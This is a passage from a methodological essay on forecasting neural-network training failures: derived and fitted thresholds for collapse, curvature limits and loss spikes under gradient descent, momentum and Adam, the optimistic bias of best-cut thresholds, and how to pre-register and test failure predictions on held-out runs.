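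Six runs are not many, and they locate the boundaries only roughly. Hwang and Hwang located the upper boundary more precisely in another experiment, where they started four runs from the collapsed model and slowly raised c from 0.14 to 0.30. At least half of the questions had recovered by c = 0.243 in three runs and by c = 0.240 in the fourth, with measurements about 0.004 apart in c. The formula for M was also accurate. At c = 0.06 it gives the leading answer 93.4% of the probability, and the first two runs at that setting ended at 93.4% and 94.0%.

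Because the boundaries were not fitted to outcomes, the original seeds are as good a test of them as the new ones. Hwang and Hwang still had to choose how large the leading probability must be for a state to count as collapsed, and they used 0.2, 0.3 or 0.95 depending on the set-up. They also excluded some runs of the small network in which the steps had become unstable.

The theory also simplifies real training by treating one problem at a time and assuming exact average gradients. In the language model, all 64 questions shared the same weights and mostly collapsed onto the same letter, so a run is closer to one observation than to 64. When c stayed fixed, collapsed models often recovered at 0.18, and in one new seed at 0.14, well below the boundary of 0.243. Hwang and Hwang suggest that the shared weights may explain this.

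A derived boundary also applies only to the configuration it was derived for. GRPO divides the reward by its standard deviation, as in Wang's experiments. If exploration is not divided by the same standard deviation, the upper boundary rises by a factor of 6.55 for the reward used here. For the majority reward, the calculated factor is 2.07, and Hwang and Hwang measured 1.89 and 2.13 in two seeds. Anyone who applied the value of 0.243 to an ordinary GRPO run would expect collapsed models to recover at settings where they stay collapsed.

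### A rougher derivation for written solutions

None of these proofs covers a model that writes out full solutions. For that case there is a shorter calculation. Suppose training adds a bonus for rare answers, equal to −c log(f), where f is the share of the group that gave the answer. Near collapse, a typical group of G samples has G − 1 copies of the leading answer and one different answer. Each copy earns 1 for being in the majority plus a bonus of c log(G/(G − 1)). The odd one out earns only a bonus, c log G. It comes out ahead if

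c log(G − 1) > 1.

For groups of 8, this means c must exceed 1/log 7, or 0.514. To test this threshold, Hwang and Hwang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 128 mathematics problems. All three runs at c = 0.45 collapsed, and none of the six at 0.6 did. Adding the bonus after GRPO's division instead of before it raises the calculated threshold to about 1.4, so a coefficient of 0.6 should be too small. All five runs with the bonus added after the division collapsed at 0.6. This is a stronger test than the first because the calculation predicted opposite results for the same coefficient.

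At c = 0.8, with the bonus before the division, two of three runs avoided collapse. The third became useless because nearly all of its solutions ran to the length limit and few gave a final answer. The threshold for collapse does not cover this kind of failure.

### Crossing the limit without failing

A derivation can also be correct for its model but predict the wrong event in a real network. On a bowl-shaped loss, gradient descent diverges when the curvature exceeds 2/η. But in neural networks trained on the whole dataset at every step, Cohen and colleagues found in 2021 that the largest curvature typically rises to about 2/η and then hovers there, which they called the edge of stability. The loss fluctuates from step to step but keeps falling over longer stretches. Using 2/η to predict failure would therefore raise false alarms on many healthy runs.

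The bowl has the same curvature everywhere, but a network's curvature changes as its weights move. *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier studies found networks past the limit can stabilize themselves, because the curvature comes down again. The derivation therefore shows that small oscillations will grow at the current curvature, but not whether the run will fail, which depends on what happens next.

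The limit also depends on the optimizer. Many optimizers use momentum, in which each step carries over a fraction β of the previous one. When each step uses the whole dataset, momentum raises the curvature limit to 2(1 + β)/η. Andreyev, Ananthkumar and colleagues (2026), in *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability*, found that momentum lowers the limit when each step uses only a few examples. They measured what they call batch sharpness, the curvature of the loss on one batch along that batch's gradient, averaged over batches. In networks trained on 8,000 images with batches of 16 or fewer, batch sharpness rose and then levelled off near 2(1 − β)/η.

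For η = 0.004, the limit without momentum is 500. With β = 0.9, it is 950 for training on the whole dataset at each step and 50 for training on small batches. A researcher who used the full-dataset formula for a small-batch run would set the threshold 19 times too high.

Andreyev and colleagues explain this with a calculation for a single weight. Suppose the curvature averages a but varies from batch to batch with variance σ². The largest stable learning rate then satisfies

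1/η = a/(2(1 + β)) + σ²/(2a(1 − β)).

Large batches differ little from one another, so σ² is small and the first term dominates. Raising β shrinks that term and allows a larger learning rate. For small batches the second term dominates, and raising β increases it because momentum accumulates the random differences between batches. Training with momentum then behaves roughly like training without it at a learning rate of η/(1 − β). A run with η = 0.001 and β = 0.9 reached about the same largest curvature as a run without momentum at η = 0.01.

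They offer this calculation to explain plateaus they had already observed, so the plateaus are weak evidence for it. They also have not proved that a run with momentum diverges when its batch sharpness passes the plateau. Curvature might level off for some other reason.

They changed the settings of runs partway through to test whether the plateau was a limit of stability. One network was training with batches of 16, η = 0.004 and β = 0.9. At step 75,000 they raised β to 0.95, which should lower the limit from 50 to 25. The loss spiked, and batch sharpness then settled around the new limit. Raising the learning rate or shrinking the batch also caused a spike. The opposite changes caused no spike, and batch sharpness climbed slowly towards the higher limit.

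Changing the batch size is the most informative of these tests because it separates two possible markers, the curvature of the loss on the whole dataset and batch sharpness. At the moment of the change, the curvature stays the same but batch sharpness jumps, so the spike that followed supports batch sharpness as the marker. The tests all used fairly small image classifiers. The predicted event is a spike from which training recovers, so crossing this limit does not predict that the run will fail.

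### How long the limit is exceeded

In some cases, a crossing causes a spike only if it lasts. Bai and colleagues show this for Adam, the optimizer whose role in loss spikes is in dispute. Adam keeps a running average v of each weight's squared gradient g². After each step,

new v = β₂ · (old v) + (1 − β₂) · g²,

where β₂ is usually close to 1. Adam divides each weight's step by √v. As a run converges, its gradients shrink and so does v, which makes the steps larger relative to the gradients.

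On a quadratic loss with curvature 1, Adam's steps become unstable once η/√v exceeds 2(1 + β₁)/(1 − β₁), where β₁ is the momentum setting. With the usual β₁ = 0.9, this limit is 38. Bai and colleagues ran Adam on this quadratic at several learning rates, and in each run the loss spiked when η/√v reached about 38. The loss surface is fixed, so changes in it can't have caused the spikes.

After the crossing, the outcome depended on how quickly v responded. In one run with β₂ = 0.99, the curvature, rescaled to account for √v and momentum, passed 2/η at step 782, and the gradients began to grow. But v still consisted mostly of old, small values and kept shrinking until step 845. Meanwhile, the steps became increasingly unstable and the loss rose sharply. In another run, with β₁ = 0.6 and β₂ = 0.5, v followed the gradients closely, the rescaled curvature stayed around 2/η, and the loss only oscillated.

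In a network with many weights, the direction of largest curvature can be unstable while the steps mostly go in other directions. In a small two-layer network, the largest rescaled curvature exceeded 2/η at ten steps, but there were only seven spikes. Spikes occurred only when the curvature along the gradient also exceeded 2/η.

This looks like a much better marker, but it comes close to restating the event. For plain gradient descent, one step changes the loss by approximately

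−η‖g‖² + ½η²‖g‖²λ_g,

where ‖g‖ is the size of the gradient and λ_g is the curvature along it. The change is positive exactly when λ_g exceeds 2/η. So the marker shows that the next step is likely to raise the loss, and its lead time, the number of steps between the prediction and the event, is close to zero. The largest curvature gives a little more warning. In another network it crossed the limit at step 179, and the spike began at step 184.

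The marker was harder to test on a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Bai and colleagues trained one with about ten million parameters and found that differences between batches made the marker too noisy to predict spikes precisely. They then required it to stay above 2/η for three consecutive steps, and the revised marker matched all seven spikes in the run.

This rule still uses the derived value 2/η, but the paper added the three-step requirement to deal with the noise, without deriving it, and then showed its success on the same run. Applying the rule at a given step also requires the curvature at the next step, so it could not have given a warning in time. The marker also exceeded the limit at a spike in a larger model with 187 million parameters, which provides some support. But the paper examined one representative spike closely, and that cannot show how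 often the marker would give false alarms over a whole run.

Bai and colleagues also point out that some spikes are harmless or even beneficial while others ruin the run, and that telling them apart is an open problem. Even with a rule that predicted every spike, researchers would need a second rule to predict which spikes ruin the run.

### Forecasts from smaller models

A large network may be too complicated for researchers to derive a threshold, and training it many times may take too much compute. They can instead measure a marker in smaller networks and extrapolate the trend, as Wortsman, Liu and colleagues (2023) did for transformers in *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities*.

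Their marker comes from attention, the part of a transformer that combines information from different tokens. For each pair of tokens, the network computes two vectors, a query q and a key k, and a score called the attention logit,

z = q·k/√d,

where d is the length of the vectors. It then converts the scores into weights that add up to 1. If one score is far above the rest, nearly all the weight goes to a single token. Earlier researchers had seen training fail in this way in a vision model with 22 billion parameters. Wortsman and colleagues suggest that the scores run away because q and k both grow with the network's weights, so their product grows with the square.

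"Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities" reports that small transformers fail in the same way as large ones if the learning rate is high enough. The larger the model, the lower the learning rate at which it diverged. The paper extrapolates from the smaller models to forecast that a larger one would become unstable at a learning rate of 0.01. When that model was trained at that rate, it did become unstable.

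This was a real prediction, since the trend came from other runs, but it was tested only once and part of it was easy. Larger models were already diverging at lower learning rates, so anyone who knew this would have expected some larger model to fail at 0.01. The attention logits add to that expectation only if they help identify how large the model must be.

Extrapolation also leaves the researcher free to choose the curve. In an invented example, the largest logit is 100 in a model with 10 million parameters, 200 at 100 million and 500 at a billion. On logarithmic scales, the best straight line comes within 8% of each value and forecasts about 1,080 at 10 billion parameters. A curve that bends slightly upwards fits all three values exactly and forecasts about 1,560. If runs fail when the logit passes 1,300, only the second curve predicts that the 10-billion-parameter run will fail. A researcher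 who chooses between the curves after seeing that run has fitted the forecast to the result.

If the value of 1,300 comes from small models that failed, that part of the forecast is fitted, and the extrapolation assumes that the same value marks failure in a much larger network.

Wortsman and colleagues then looked for undocumented problems. They found that gradients shrink as models grow and as the learning rate rises. AdamW, a common variant of Adam, divides by √v + ε instead of √v, where ε is a small constant, typically 10⁻⁸, that prevents division by zero. When √v falls to 10⁻⁸, ε halves the step, and smaller gradients reduce it further. The researchers concluded that the default ε is too large for big models and makes their updates too small.

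A trend holds only while the rest of the configuration stays the same. An existing remedy, qk-layernorm, rescales the queries and keys before the network compares them. With it, a model with 1.2 billion parameters trained successfully at a learning rate of 0.3, thirty times the rate in the forecast. A forecast based on models without qk-layernorm therefore does not apply to models that have it.

### Why the best cut looks better than it is

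For many markers, the researcher fits the threshold to a set of finished runs instead of deriving it or extrapolating it from a trend. The researcher tries every possible threshold and keeps the one with the fewest errors. That threshold will usually do worse on new runs, because it was chosen for its success on the old ones. *Dangers of Using "Optimal" Cutpoints in the Evaluation of Prognostic Factors* (Altman, Lausen and colleagues, 1994) warned medical researchers about this problem in measurements used to predict how patients will fare.

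We can work out how large the effect is for a marker that has nothing to do with failure. We list n runs, half of which failed, from the highest marker value to the lowest, and keep a running total down the list, adding 1 for each failed run and subtracting 1 for each healthy one. If we put the cut where the total is T, predicting failure for all runs above it gets n/2 + T runs right, and predicting failure for all runs below it gets n/2 − T right. The best cut is therefore where the total is farthest from zero.

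For a useless marker, the list is in random order. The total starts and ends at zero, but in between it strays from zero by about 0.87√n on average at its farthest point. The expected accuracy of the best cut is therefore roughly

0.5 + 0.87/√n.

With 20 runs, this formula gives an accuracy of 69%. The exact figure is 67.2% (0.5 + 3.43/20), because the greatest distance averages 3.43 over all 184,756 possible orders of ten failed and ten healthy runs. On new runs with the same base rate, the cut would be right half the time.

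With some luck, a useless marker can score above the average. In about 5% of the possible orders, the best cut gets at least 16 of the 20 runs right. If a researcher tries ten independent useless markers, the chance that at least one reaches 80% accuracy is about 42%. Adding runs helps slowly. With 100 runs, the best cut for a single useless marker still averages almost 59%, and halving the excess over 50% takes four times as many runs.

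The problem is milder when the marker is related to failure, but a small set of runs may still not be enough to determine the threshold. In the earlier table of ten invented runs, thresholds of 16, 20 and 25 each classify eight runs correctly. A threshold of 16 gives two false alarms and misses no failures, while 25 gives no false alarms and misses two failures. Someone who fits the threshold can choose whichever looks best, but someone who derives it from the learning rate has to use 20.

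### The nine networks again

The separation in Oskin's networks is perfect, but there are few runs. The earlier figure of 1/126 was the chance that an irrelevant quantity would rank the four failed networks highest. But nothing fixed the direction beforehand, and a quantity that was lowest in the failed networks would have looked just as convincing. The chance that an irrelevant quantity would separate the networks perfectly in either direction is therefore 2/126, or about 1.6%.

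A coincidence therefore takes only about half as many irrelevant quantities as before. With 50 independent ones instead of 100, the chance that at least one separates the two groups perfectly is already

1 − (1 − 2/126)⁵⁰ ≈ 0.55.

The 50 is an illustration, not a count of what Oskin measured. Quantities from the same network tend to be correlated, so 50 of them offer fewer opportunities for a chance result than 50 independent ones would. But a researcher can summarize a single quantity in several ways, such as its average over the layers or its value in the last layer, and each summary adds another opportunity. The 100-degree rule uses one such summary, the largest angle in any layer.

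The position of the cut is a separate choice. A cut at 100 degrees has no geometrical justification, unlike one at 90 degrees, beyond which a layer pushes the signal away from the network's final answer. On these nine networks, any cut between the largest angle in the good networks and the smallest maximum angle among the four failed networks would also have made no errors. The choice would matter if a new network's maximum angle fell inside that gap.

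## What must be fixed before the test runs start

Only new networks can test Oskin's 100-degree rule, and someone has to decide which of them failed. A network that ends at a perplexity of 20.5 would fall between his worst success, at 19.7, and his mildest failure, at 21.6. A researcher who had already seen its angles could call it failed or healthy, whichever suited the rule. The researcher faces similar choices about when to measure the angle, how many networks to train and what to do when a run crashes. Pre-registration settles these choices by putting the prediction and its test in a dated, unalterable record before the test data exist.

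### The failure label

An absolute rule compares a run with a fixed value, such as a final loss of 3.5. A relative rule compares a run with its own best value. For example, Zhang and colleagues defined divergence by how far the loss had risen above its lowest point. Three invented runs show how the two rules can disagree.

| Run | Lowest loss | Final loss | Absolute rule: fails if it ends above 3.5 | Relative rule: fails if it ends more than 0.5 above its lowest loss |
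|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2.9 | 3.0 | healthy | healthy |
| Q | 2.7 | 3.3 | healthy | failed |
| R | 4.8 | 4.9 | failed | healthy |

Run Q learned well and then got worse, while run R never learned much. Which runs should be labeled failures depends on whether the explanation is about divergence, as in Q, or poor results, as in R.

Researchers don't share one definition of collapse, and both absolute and relative rules can mislabel runs. An absolute rule that suits one configuration can label every run of another as a failure, because a small model may never get its loss below 3.5 whatever its seed. A relative rule can count a trivial change as a failure. For example, an accuracy that peaks at 0.02 and falls to 0.009 has dropped below half its maximum, although the network never learned anything.

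In the workshop paper *Natural Ungrokking*, Li and Sreedhar (2026) use labels that distinguish runs like Q and R. They trained language models with 11.5 million parameters and tracked a grammar rule that a model can learn and then lose within one run. After "Sue cried because", the next pronoun should be "she", although "he" is more common in the training text. One model trained on web text chose correctly on 94% of test items by step 925 and on almost none by step 3,500. A run counts as having learned the rule if its accuracy reaches 0.8. If its accuracy then ends at 0.6 or below, the run is labeled "displaced". A run that never reaches 0.8 is labeled "never". Li and Sreedhar smooth accuracy over three measurements and define the ending accuracy as the average of the last tenth of the measurements. Without such details, two people could label the same run differently.

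Rabby and Auer (2026), in *When Graph-JEPA Learns the Wrong Thing*, chose an absolute label. Their network represents a scientific paper as a small graph of claims, methods and results, and learns to predict the internal representation of a hidden part from the parts it can see. To test it, they ranked the corresponding parts of 57,903 papers by similarity to the prediction and noted the rank r of the correct one. The score, in bits, is

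(log₂ N!)/N − average of log₂ r,

where N is the number of candidates. The first term is the average of log₂ r for a random ranking, so guessing scores 0 and a perfect network scores 14.379. Each extra bit halves the typical rank.

Before computing any results, Rabby and Auer saved to disk a threshold that counts a network as collapsed if it recovers less than 1.0 bits. Such a network typically ranks the correct part around 10,650th or worse, compared with about 21,300th for guessing. The original network recovered 0.00 bits. Of eleven later versions, ten recovered between 11.808 and 14.379 bits and one recovered 0.307. Any threshold between 0.307 and 11.808 would have given those eleven the same labels.

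The same file held ten other thresholds, and some of them led to results unfavorable to Rabby and Auer. They had planned to train on a new target, the evidence for and against each claim, but only if at most 20% of the opposing evidence were exact duplicates. The share was 25.96%, and they reported the target as unusable. They added another threshold because an earlier version of their software had compared a configuration with itself and reported the match as a successful control. "Before any results" can therefore only mean before the results of the final version.

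### Runs that outlast the budget

A run that looks healthy at its last step might have failed a thousand steps later. Statisticians call such a run censored, because we know only that it had not failed when observation stopped. With a budget of 100,000 steps, nobody would have seen the loss spike in K2-Horizon near step 199,555.

The step budget affects the base rate of failure. If 1% of the surviving runs fail in every thousand steps, about 10% will have failed after 10,000 steps and almost 40% after 50,000. An alarm that counts as false under the shorter budget may be correct under the longer one. Each registered prediction should therefore state the budget, as in "this run will fail within 50,000 steps", and every run should get the same budget. If budgets have to differ, survival analysis, a set of methods from medical statistics, can use each run for as many steps as it completed.

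Some runs are still changing when the budget ends. Li and Sreedhar call a run "unstable" and give it no final label if its smoothed accuracy moved by 0.2 or more during the last stretch. For the pronoun rule, six of the nine runs on web text were unstable, two never learned the rule and only one was displaced. However, another table in the paper lists all three runs on the full web corpus as displaced, while the first table lists all three as unstable. The paper seems to apply two different criteria to the same outcome, and the verdict that the pronoun rule "dies" on the full web corpus depends on which criterion is used.

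### Labels that contain the marker

Suppose the explanation is that training collapses when a network's internal signals shrink to a few directions. Researchers often measure this with the effective rank, roughly the number of directions the signals occupy. If the failure label also defines collapse as a low effective rank, every run that ends with a low rank counts as collapsed by definition, so the prediction cannot be wrong.

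Rabby and Auer avoided this by defining collapse in bits. The internal signals of their original network had an effective rank between 18 and 47 out of a possible 128, which looks healthy, but the network recovered nothing. If they had defined collapse by rank, they would have missed both the failure and the fact that rank was a poor marker of it.

A failure label defined partly by the marker can mislead almost as badly. Suppose 10 of 100 runs end with poor accuracy and 10 end with a low rank, the two are unrelated, and one run has both. If "failed" means poor accuracy or low rank, 19 runs failed, and a rule that predicts failure for the 10 low-rank runs is right every time. The same rule is right for only one of those 10 runs if "failed" means poor accuracy alone.

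The overlap can be hard to spot when the marker and the label have different names. Li and Sreedhar's marker is the contrast margin, the average over a set of prompts of

log p(she) − log p(he),

where p is the probability the model gives each word. Their label rests on accuracy, and a test item counts as correct if "she" is more probable than "he". Both therefore compare the same two probabilities, though on different prompts. In all 18 runs on unedited text, the margin ended positive exactly when accuracy ended above one half. The definitions almost guarantee that result, so it is weak evidence about why a model loses the rule. The two can still come apart. In one later experiment the average margin ended slightly positive while accuracy stayed low.

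### The time of the prediction

A marker can forecast a failure only if someone can measure it before the failure begins. Li and Sreedhar predicted that the contrast margin would cross zero at about the time the model stopped following the pronoun rule. In the two web runs where the margin was large enough to use, it crossed zero at steps 2,800 and 2,900, and the behavior collapsed at steps 2,800 and 3,000. The timing prediction was correct, but the lead time was at most 100 steps, and they measured only every 100 steps, so the margin can detect the collapse but not forecast it. Their other marker, how often the training text supports the rule, is available before training starts and can be used to forecast the failure, but the forecast is the same for every seed.

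A registration should name a decision step, the training step at which someone reads the marker and the predictions become final. Otherwise a researcher can look at every checkpoint and report the one where the marker separates the runs best. That search would overstate how well the marker predicts failure, just as searching for the best threshold does.

An alarm that can go off at any step is more likely to go off by accident in a longer run. If a healthy run has a 1% chance of crossing the threshold by accident at each check, and the checks are independent, 100 checks will produce at least one false alarm in 63% of healthy runs. A researcher can still test such an alarm, like Wang's, fairly by counting false alarms over the whole run.

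The test also needs a rule for runs that fail before the decision step. If a network's loss is already infinite when the marker is measured, the marker has not predicted the failure, whether its value is 300 degrees or missing. If ten of sixteen failures happen that early, including them could make a useless forecast look good.

The lead time needed depends on the purpose of the prediction. A warning a few hundred steps ahead may be enough to save a checkpoint and lower the learning rate. If the purpose is to save compute by stopping runs that would fail, a prediction made after 90% of the compute budget has been used can save at most a tenth of each run.

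### A complete registration

A registration has to state the marker and how to measure it, the threshold and its direction, the failure label, the decision step, the number of seeds, what happens to excluded and crashed runs, the pass mark, and the result that would refute the explanation. The invented example below turns Oskin's 100-degree rule into a forecast.

| Item | Text |
|---|---|
| Explanation | In runs that will fail, at least one layer starts early to push the internal signal away from the network's answer, and later training does not correct it. |
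| Configuration | Oskin's recipe for GPT-2 small, 272,687 steps, with the attached code for every run. |
| Marker | For each of the 12 layers, we average the angle between what the layer adds and the network's final answer over the 1,000 attached passages, which no run trains on. The marker is the largest of the 12 averages. |
| Decision step | We measure the marker once, at step 50,000, and publish all predictions before any run continues. |
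| Threshold and direction | Above 100 degrees, the run will fail. At 100 degrees or below, it will not. |
| Failure label | A run fails if its perplexity on the attached test text is above 21 at the last step, or if its loss becomes infinite or undefined after step 50,000. |
| Undecided runs | A run that ends above 21 gets no label if its perplexity fell by more than 0.5 over the last tenth of the steps. |
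| Seeds | The 40 seeds in the attached list. We will add none. |
| Crashes and exclusions | After a hardware fault, we resume the run from its last checkpoint. We exclude a run only if its loss becomes infinite or undefined by step 50,000, and we report every exclusion. |
| Pass mark | The rule catches at least 75% of the failed runs, at least 75% of its alarms are genuine, and the marker has a higher AUC than perplexity at step 50,000. |
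| No verdict | Fewer than 10 runs fail, fewer than 10 stay healthy, or more than 4 get no label. |
| Refutation | If there is a verdict and the marker's AUC is below 0.7, we give up the explanation for this configuration. |

A useless marker is unlikely to reach the pass mark. If 16 of the 40 runs fail and the rule marks 16 runs at random, the chance that it catches at least 12 of the failures is about 1 in 3,000. A pass mark of 60% correct predictions would be too weak, because predicting "healthy" for all 40 runs would reach it. The comparison with perplexity tests whether the angle is needed to identify networks that will fail, since they may already have a high perplexity at step 50,000.

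Missing the pass mark would not necessarily refute the explanation. If the failed runs have the largest angles but most of those angles lie between 90 and 100 degrees, the threshold is too high. The explanation might still be correct, and the researcher could register a lower threshold for new runs. An AUC below 0.7 would count against the explanation, which requires the angle to separate failed runs from successful ones well at step 50,000.

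The rule for handling crashes is especially important in a study of training failure. Liu and Tan (2026) registered such a rule for *TypedCSIP*, a preprint about classifying conflicts between Chinese laws. If the hardware or its memory fails, a program retries the same seed up to twice. If the training itself fails, the program replaces the seed with the next one from a backup list. This rule is sensible for comparing the accuracy of two methods, but a study of training failure that used it would discard the outcomes it needs to count.

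*Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) recommends registering in two stages. Researchers record the question, the outcome, the data split, the metrics and the methods for comparison before they fit anything, and register again before they open the test data. For a fitted threshold, the researcher would make the first record before searching the old runs, then add the chosen threshold in the second record before the new runs begin. The first record shows readers how much freedom the researcher had in choosing the threshold.

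### Proving the date

Many researchers put their predictions in a public git repository, which records successive versions of files. Each saved version, called a commit, has a date, but this date comes from the author's own computer, and the author can rewrite the history. An outsider can trust the date only if a public host or another person received the commit before the runs started. A file on the researcher's own disk, like the one with Rabby and Auer's thresholds, has the same weakness.

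A hash shows that a text has not changed. The hash function SHA-256 turns any file into a string of 64 characters, and in practice nobody can produce a different file with the same string. A researcher can keep the prediction secret until the runs finish by publishing the string before they start and the file afterward. The string contains no date, so the researcher has to publish it somewhere that records the date.

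A third-party registry such as the Open Science Framework puts its own date on each document and keeps the original when the author submits a revision. Liu and Tan registered their test there in May 2026, with hashes of their scripts. Instead of choosing seeds themselves, they used a calculation that anyone can repeat. They converted the first eight characters of the hash of an earlier registration into the number 2,248,653,989 and used it to start the random number generator that picked 18 seeds and 12 backups.

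Registering predictions doesn't prove that the runs took place afterwards. A researcher could complete the runs privately, see which predictions hold and then register those. Taking the seeds from a public random number that appears only after registration, such as a lottery draw, would prevent this. The researcher could still have done pilot runs with other seeds. These don't invalidate the test, but readers who don't know about them will think the prediction was riskier than it was.

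### Second attempts and long ledgers

Liu and Tan fixed the number of seeds at 18 per method and ruled out adding more. To pass, the new method had to beat the standard one by an average of at least 0.8 percentage points on a score that weights all five classes equally, and the lower ends of two different 95% confidence intervals had to be above zero. If the main test failed, they would abandon the whole family of methods. The method passed with a gain of 0.916 points, and the gain was 1.288 points in a repeat with a different pretrained model.

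This was a second attempt, however. One day before that registration, Liu and Tan had registered a nine-seed test of an earlier version of the method, and it narrowly missed the same pass mark. They then doubled the number of seeds and changed the method. After the second test, they ran the earlier version on the 18 new seeds, and it gained 1.137 points, more than the revised version. The first failure may therefore have been due to the small number of seeds. They could not add seeds to a registered test, but they could still start again with a new registration. A method with no real advantage would pass a single test at most 2.5% of the time, so two independent attempts raise its chance of passing at least once to about 5%. This increase is modest, and readers can allow for it because Liu and Tan disclose both attempts.

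The problem grows with the number of predictions. Li and Sreedhar registered 42 predictions, of which 22 passed, 12 failed and 8 could not be scored because a condition set in advance for a valid measurement did not hold. Someone tossing a coin for each of the 34 scored predictions would get at least 22 right about 6% of the time. But the predictions differ in difficulty and many depend on the same runs, so the total is not very informative, and it is more useful to look at the results for each group of predictions.

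| Group of predictions | Passed | Failed | Unscoreable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which rules survive on children's stories and on web text | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| How survival follows from counts of supporting evidence | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Removing the evidence for the pronoun rule destroys it | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Adding evidence restores it | 3 | 3 | 2 |

The predictions about removing evidence did best. Li and Sreedhar changed "she" to "he" after girls' names in the children's stories, and the rule disappeared in all three runs in which they changed every case. Adding evidence to the web text never restored the rule, even at three times the density that sustains it in the stories. That outcome met one of the seven refutation conditions they had set in advance, and one other condition was also met. The passes in the last row include the prediction that a tiny dose would not work.

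The two failures in the second row matter most for a threshold. Li and Sreedhar expected a rule to survive when its evidence outweighs the competing pattern, but their registered count did not put the rules in the right order. It also missed every girl's name in the web text. A simpler count, which they examined afterwards, gives a ratio of evidence to competition below 1 for the two rules that collapsed and above 1 for all the others. The threshold of 1 that this suggests is so far only fitted to known results. They plan to test it on three seeds that they have trained but not yet evaluated.

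Conditions that make a prediction unscoreable can protect a theory if they mostly remove failures. Here they excluded one success and prevented one possible refutation. A partial edit that changed 64.5% of the cases destroyed the pronoun rule as predicted, but Li and Sreedhar discarded the result because the edit also damaged two unrelated abilities. In another experiment, the refutation condition required a usable margin in at least two of three runs, but only one run had it, so that condition could not refute the explanation.

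That experiment came from an amendment. After the added evidence failed to restore the rule, Li and Sreedhar suspected that about a third of it had arrived too late in training. They registered a new test that concentrated the evidence before the collapse, and no run recovered. An amendment like this is harmless because it is dated and has its own new runs. Changes to the scoring need more care. Li and Sreedhar fixed two scoring rules for a later experiment after its runs had finished, though before they computed the verdicts. Elsewhere they applied their limits strictly, scoring one prediction as failed for missing its limit by 0.008.

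A registered test can also be too easy. In an example from Hofman and colleagues, predictions of whether a social media message will get at least ten reposts are close to 100% accurate, because very few messages get that many. Predictions of the number of reposts, made from the same data, explain only about 35% of the variation. A researcher who registered "at least 95% accuracy" for the first task would pass without learning much about what makes messages spread.

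### When the registered prediction fails

A small public project from 2026 shows how a failed prediction can affect a hypothesis, though it concerns what transformers learn, not whether their training fails. The hypothesis was that a network's internal signal contains a piece of information exactly when the network needs it to predict the next token. To test this, the researcher trained a small classifier to recover the information from the signal and compared its accuracy on the trained network with that on an untrained one.

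One network learned to continue paths through mazes. The next step depends on the current cell and the goal but not on the starting cell, so the researcher registered a prediction that the gap in accuracy for the starting cell would be at most 0.10. The gap was 0.152, and the researcher then weakened the hypothesis by adding that networks also copy information forward from where it appears in the input, whether or not they need it.

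The next test used web server logs. The new version predicted that the network would carry forward the size of the first request, with a gap of at least 0.10, and the gap was 0.168. It also predicted a gap of at most 0.10 for the running count of large responses, which does not appear at any one place in the input. That gap was 0.29, and it was still 0.22 after a correction for position in the log. The correction was not in the registration, but it could only have helped the prediction.

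Only the claim about copying was left, and it has one successful prediction, the first request. The researcher also counts the starting cell, but the dated record shows that the claim was made to explain the maze result, so that result cannot test it.

But registering the remaining claim did not make it strong. Transformers have a path that carries signals from layer to layer, and the researcher concedes that copying may be little more than a restatement of this. Szollosi, Kellen and colleagues argued in *Is Preregistration Worthwhile?* (2020) that pre-registration does not improve a weak theory. Someone could use a date, a hash and a strict pass mark to register the prediction that runs with odd-numbered seeds will fail, and there would still be no reason to expect it to hold.

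The objection is right about where theories come from, but a registration is meant to protect the test. It can also expose a weak theory early, because a vague explanation leaves rows of the table empty. To register the prediction about spectral norms, Keskin would have needed to name a value below which networks fail. Measuring a few untrained networks to choose that value would have shown that the norm hardly varies, though Keskin could still have picked a value without measuring any.

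There is little evidence on whether registration changes what researchers do. Hofman and colleagues interviewed machine learning researchers who had used their template in a practice exercise. The participants saw important strengths in it, and several might have reported biased estimates of performance without it. This is a judgement about what they would otherwise have done, based on one exercise. It supports the claim that registration makes estimates less biased, but Szollosi and colleagues' objection is about the quality of the theory, which the exercise did not test.

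## Testing the threshold on held-out runs

A held-out run is one that was not used to form the explanation or set its threshold. It may differ from the earlier runs only in its random seed, or it may train a different network on a different task. A run that differs more from the earlier ones can refute a more general claim.

| What the researcher holds out | What a bad result refutes | How information can leak in |
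|---|---|---|
| One known run at a time | That this way of setting the threshold works on runs it did not use | The researcher chose the marker and the failure label with every run in view |
| Fresh seeds of the same configuration | That the threshold separates failed from healthy runs in this configuration | The seeds change only part of the randomness, or the researcher selects them after seeing results |
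| A new configuration | That the threshold still holds when the settings change | The new settings lie very close to old ones |
| A new architecture or task | That the explanation is general | The researcher adjusts the marker to suit the new network |

### Leaving out one known run at a time

A researcher can test a threshold on existing runs without training new ones. The researcher sets one run aside, picks the threshold from the others, predicts the outcome of the missing run, and then repeats this for every other run. This method, called leave-one-out cross-validation, removes the advantage a threshold has when it is tested on the same runs used to choose it.

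Leave-one-out validation does not test the choice of marker. Suppose we set the threshold for Oskin's nine networks midway between the largest angle among the good networks and the smallest among the failed ones. Leaving out a network moves the threshold only if the network has one of those two angles, so at least seven of the nine predictions must be right. The same holds for any quantity that separates the nine networks perfectly, even by coincidence.

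To test the search as well, the researcher would have to repeat it from scratch for each network left out, without knowing how that network turned out. A person who has already looked at all nine networks can't do this, but a program that screens a fixed list of measurements can.

### Fresh seeds

Researchers can also use new runs to test their choice of marker. *Reward Observability and the Limits of Offline Checkpoint Selection*, the study in which five of eight identical world-model runs collapsed, screened 108 candidate markers on 17 runs. It scored each marker by its rank correlation with the runs' outcomes, which is 1 if the two put the runs in the same order, −1 if the orders are opposite, and near 0 if they are unrelated. The best candidate reached 0.82 in absolute value. The researchers then shuffled the outcomes among the runs to see how well the best of 108 markers would do by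 chance, and none of the real candidates did better than that. On 12 new runs, the best candidate's correlations were −0.17 and −0.09.

The study also tested a fixed threshold on the reward observability fraction, which is roughly the share of what drives the model's reward prediction that upcoming observations could reveal. Based on 19 existing runs, the researchers chose to flag any run in which this fraction fell more than 0.05 below its earlier peak. Among those 19, two collapsed runs had drops of 0.061 and 0.064, and no healthy run had a drop larger than 0.044. On 13 later runs, the rule caught two collapses, missed seven and raised one false alarm.

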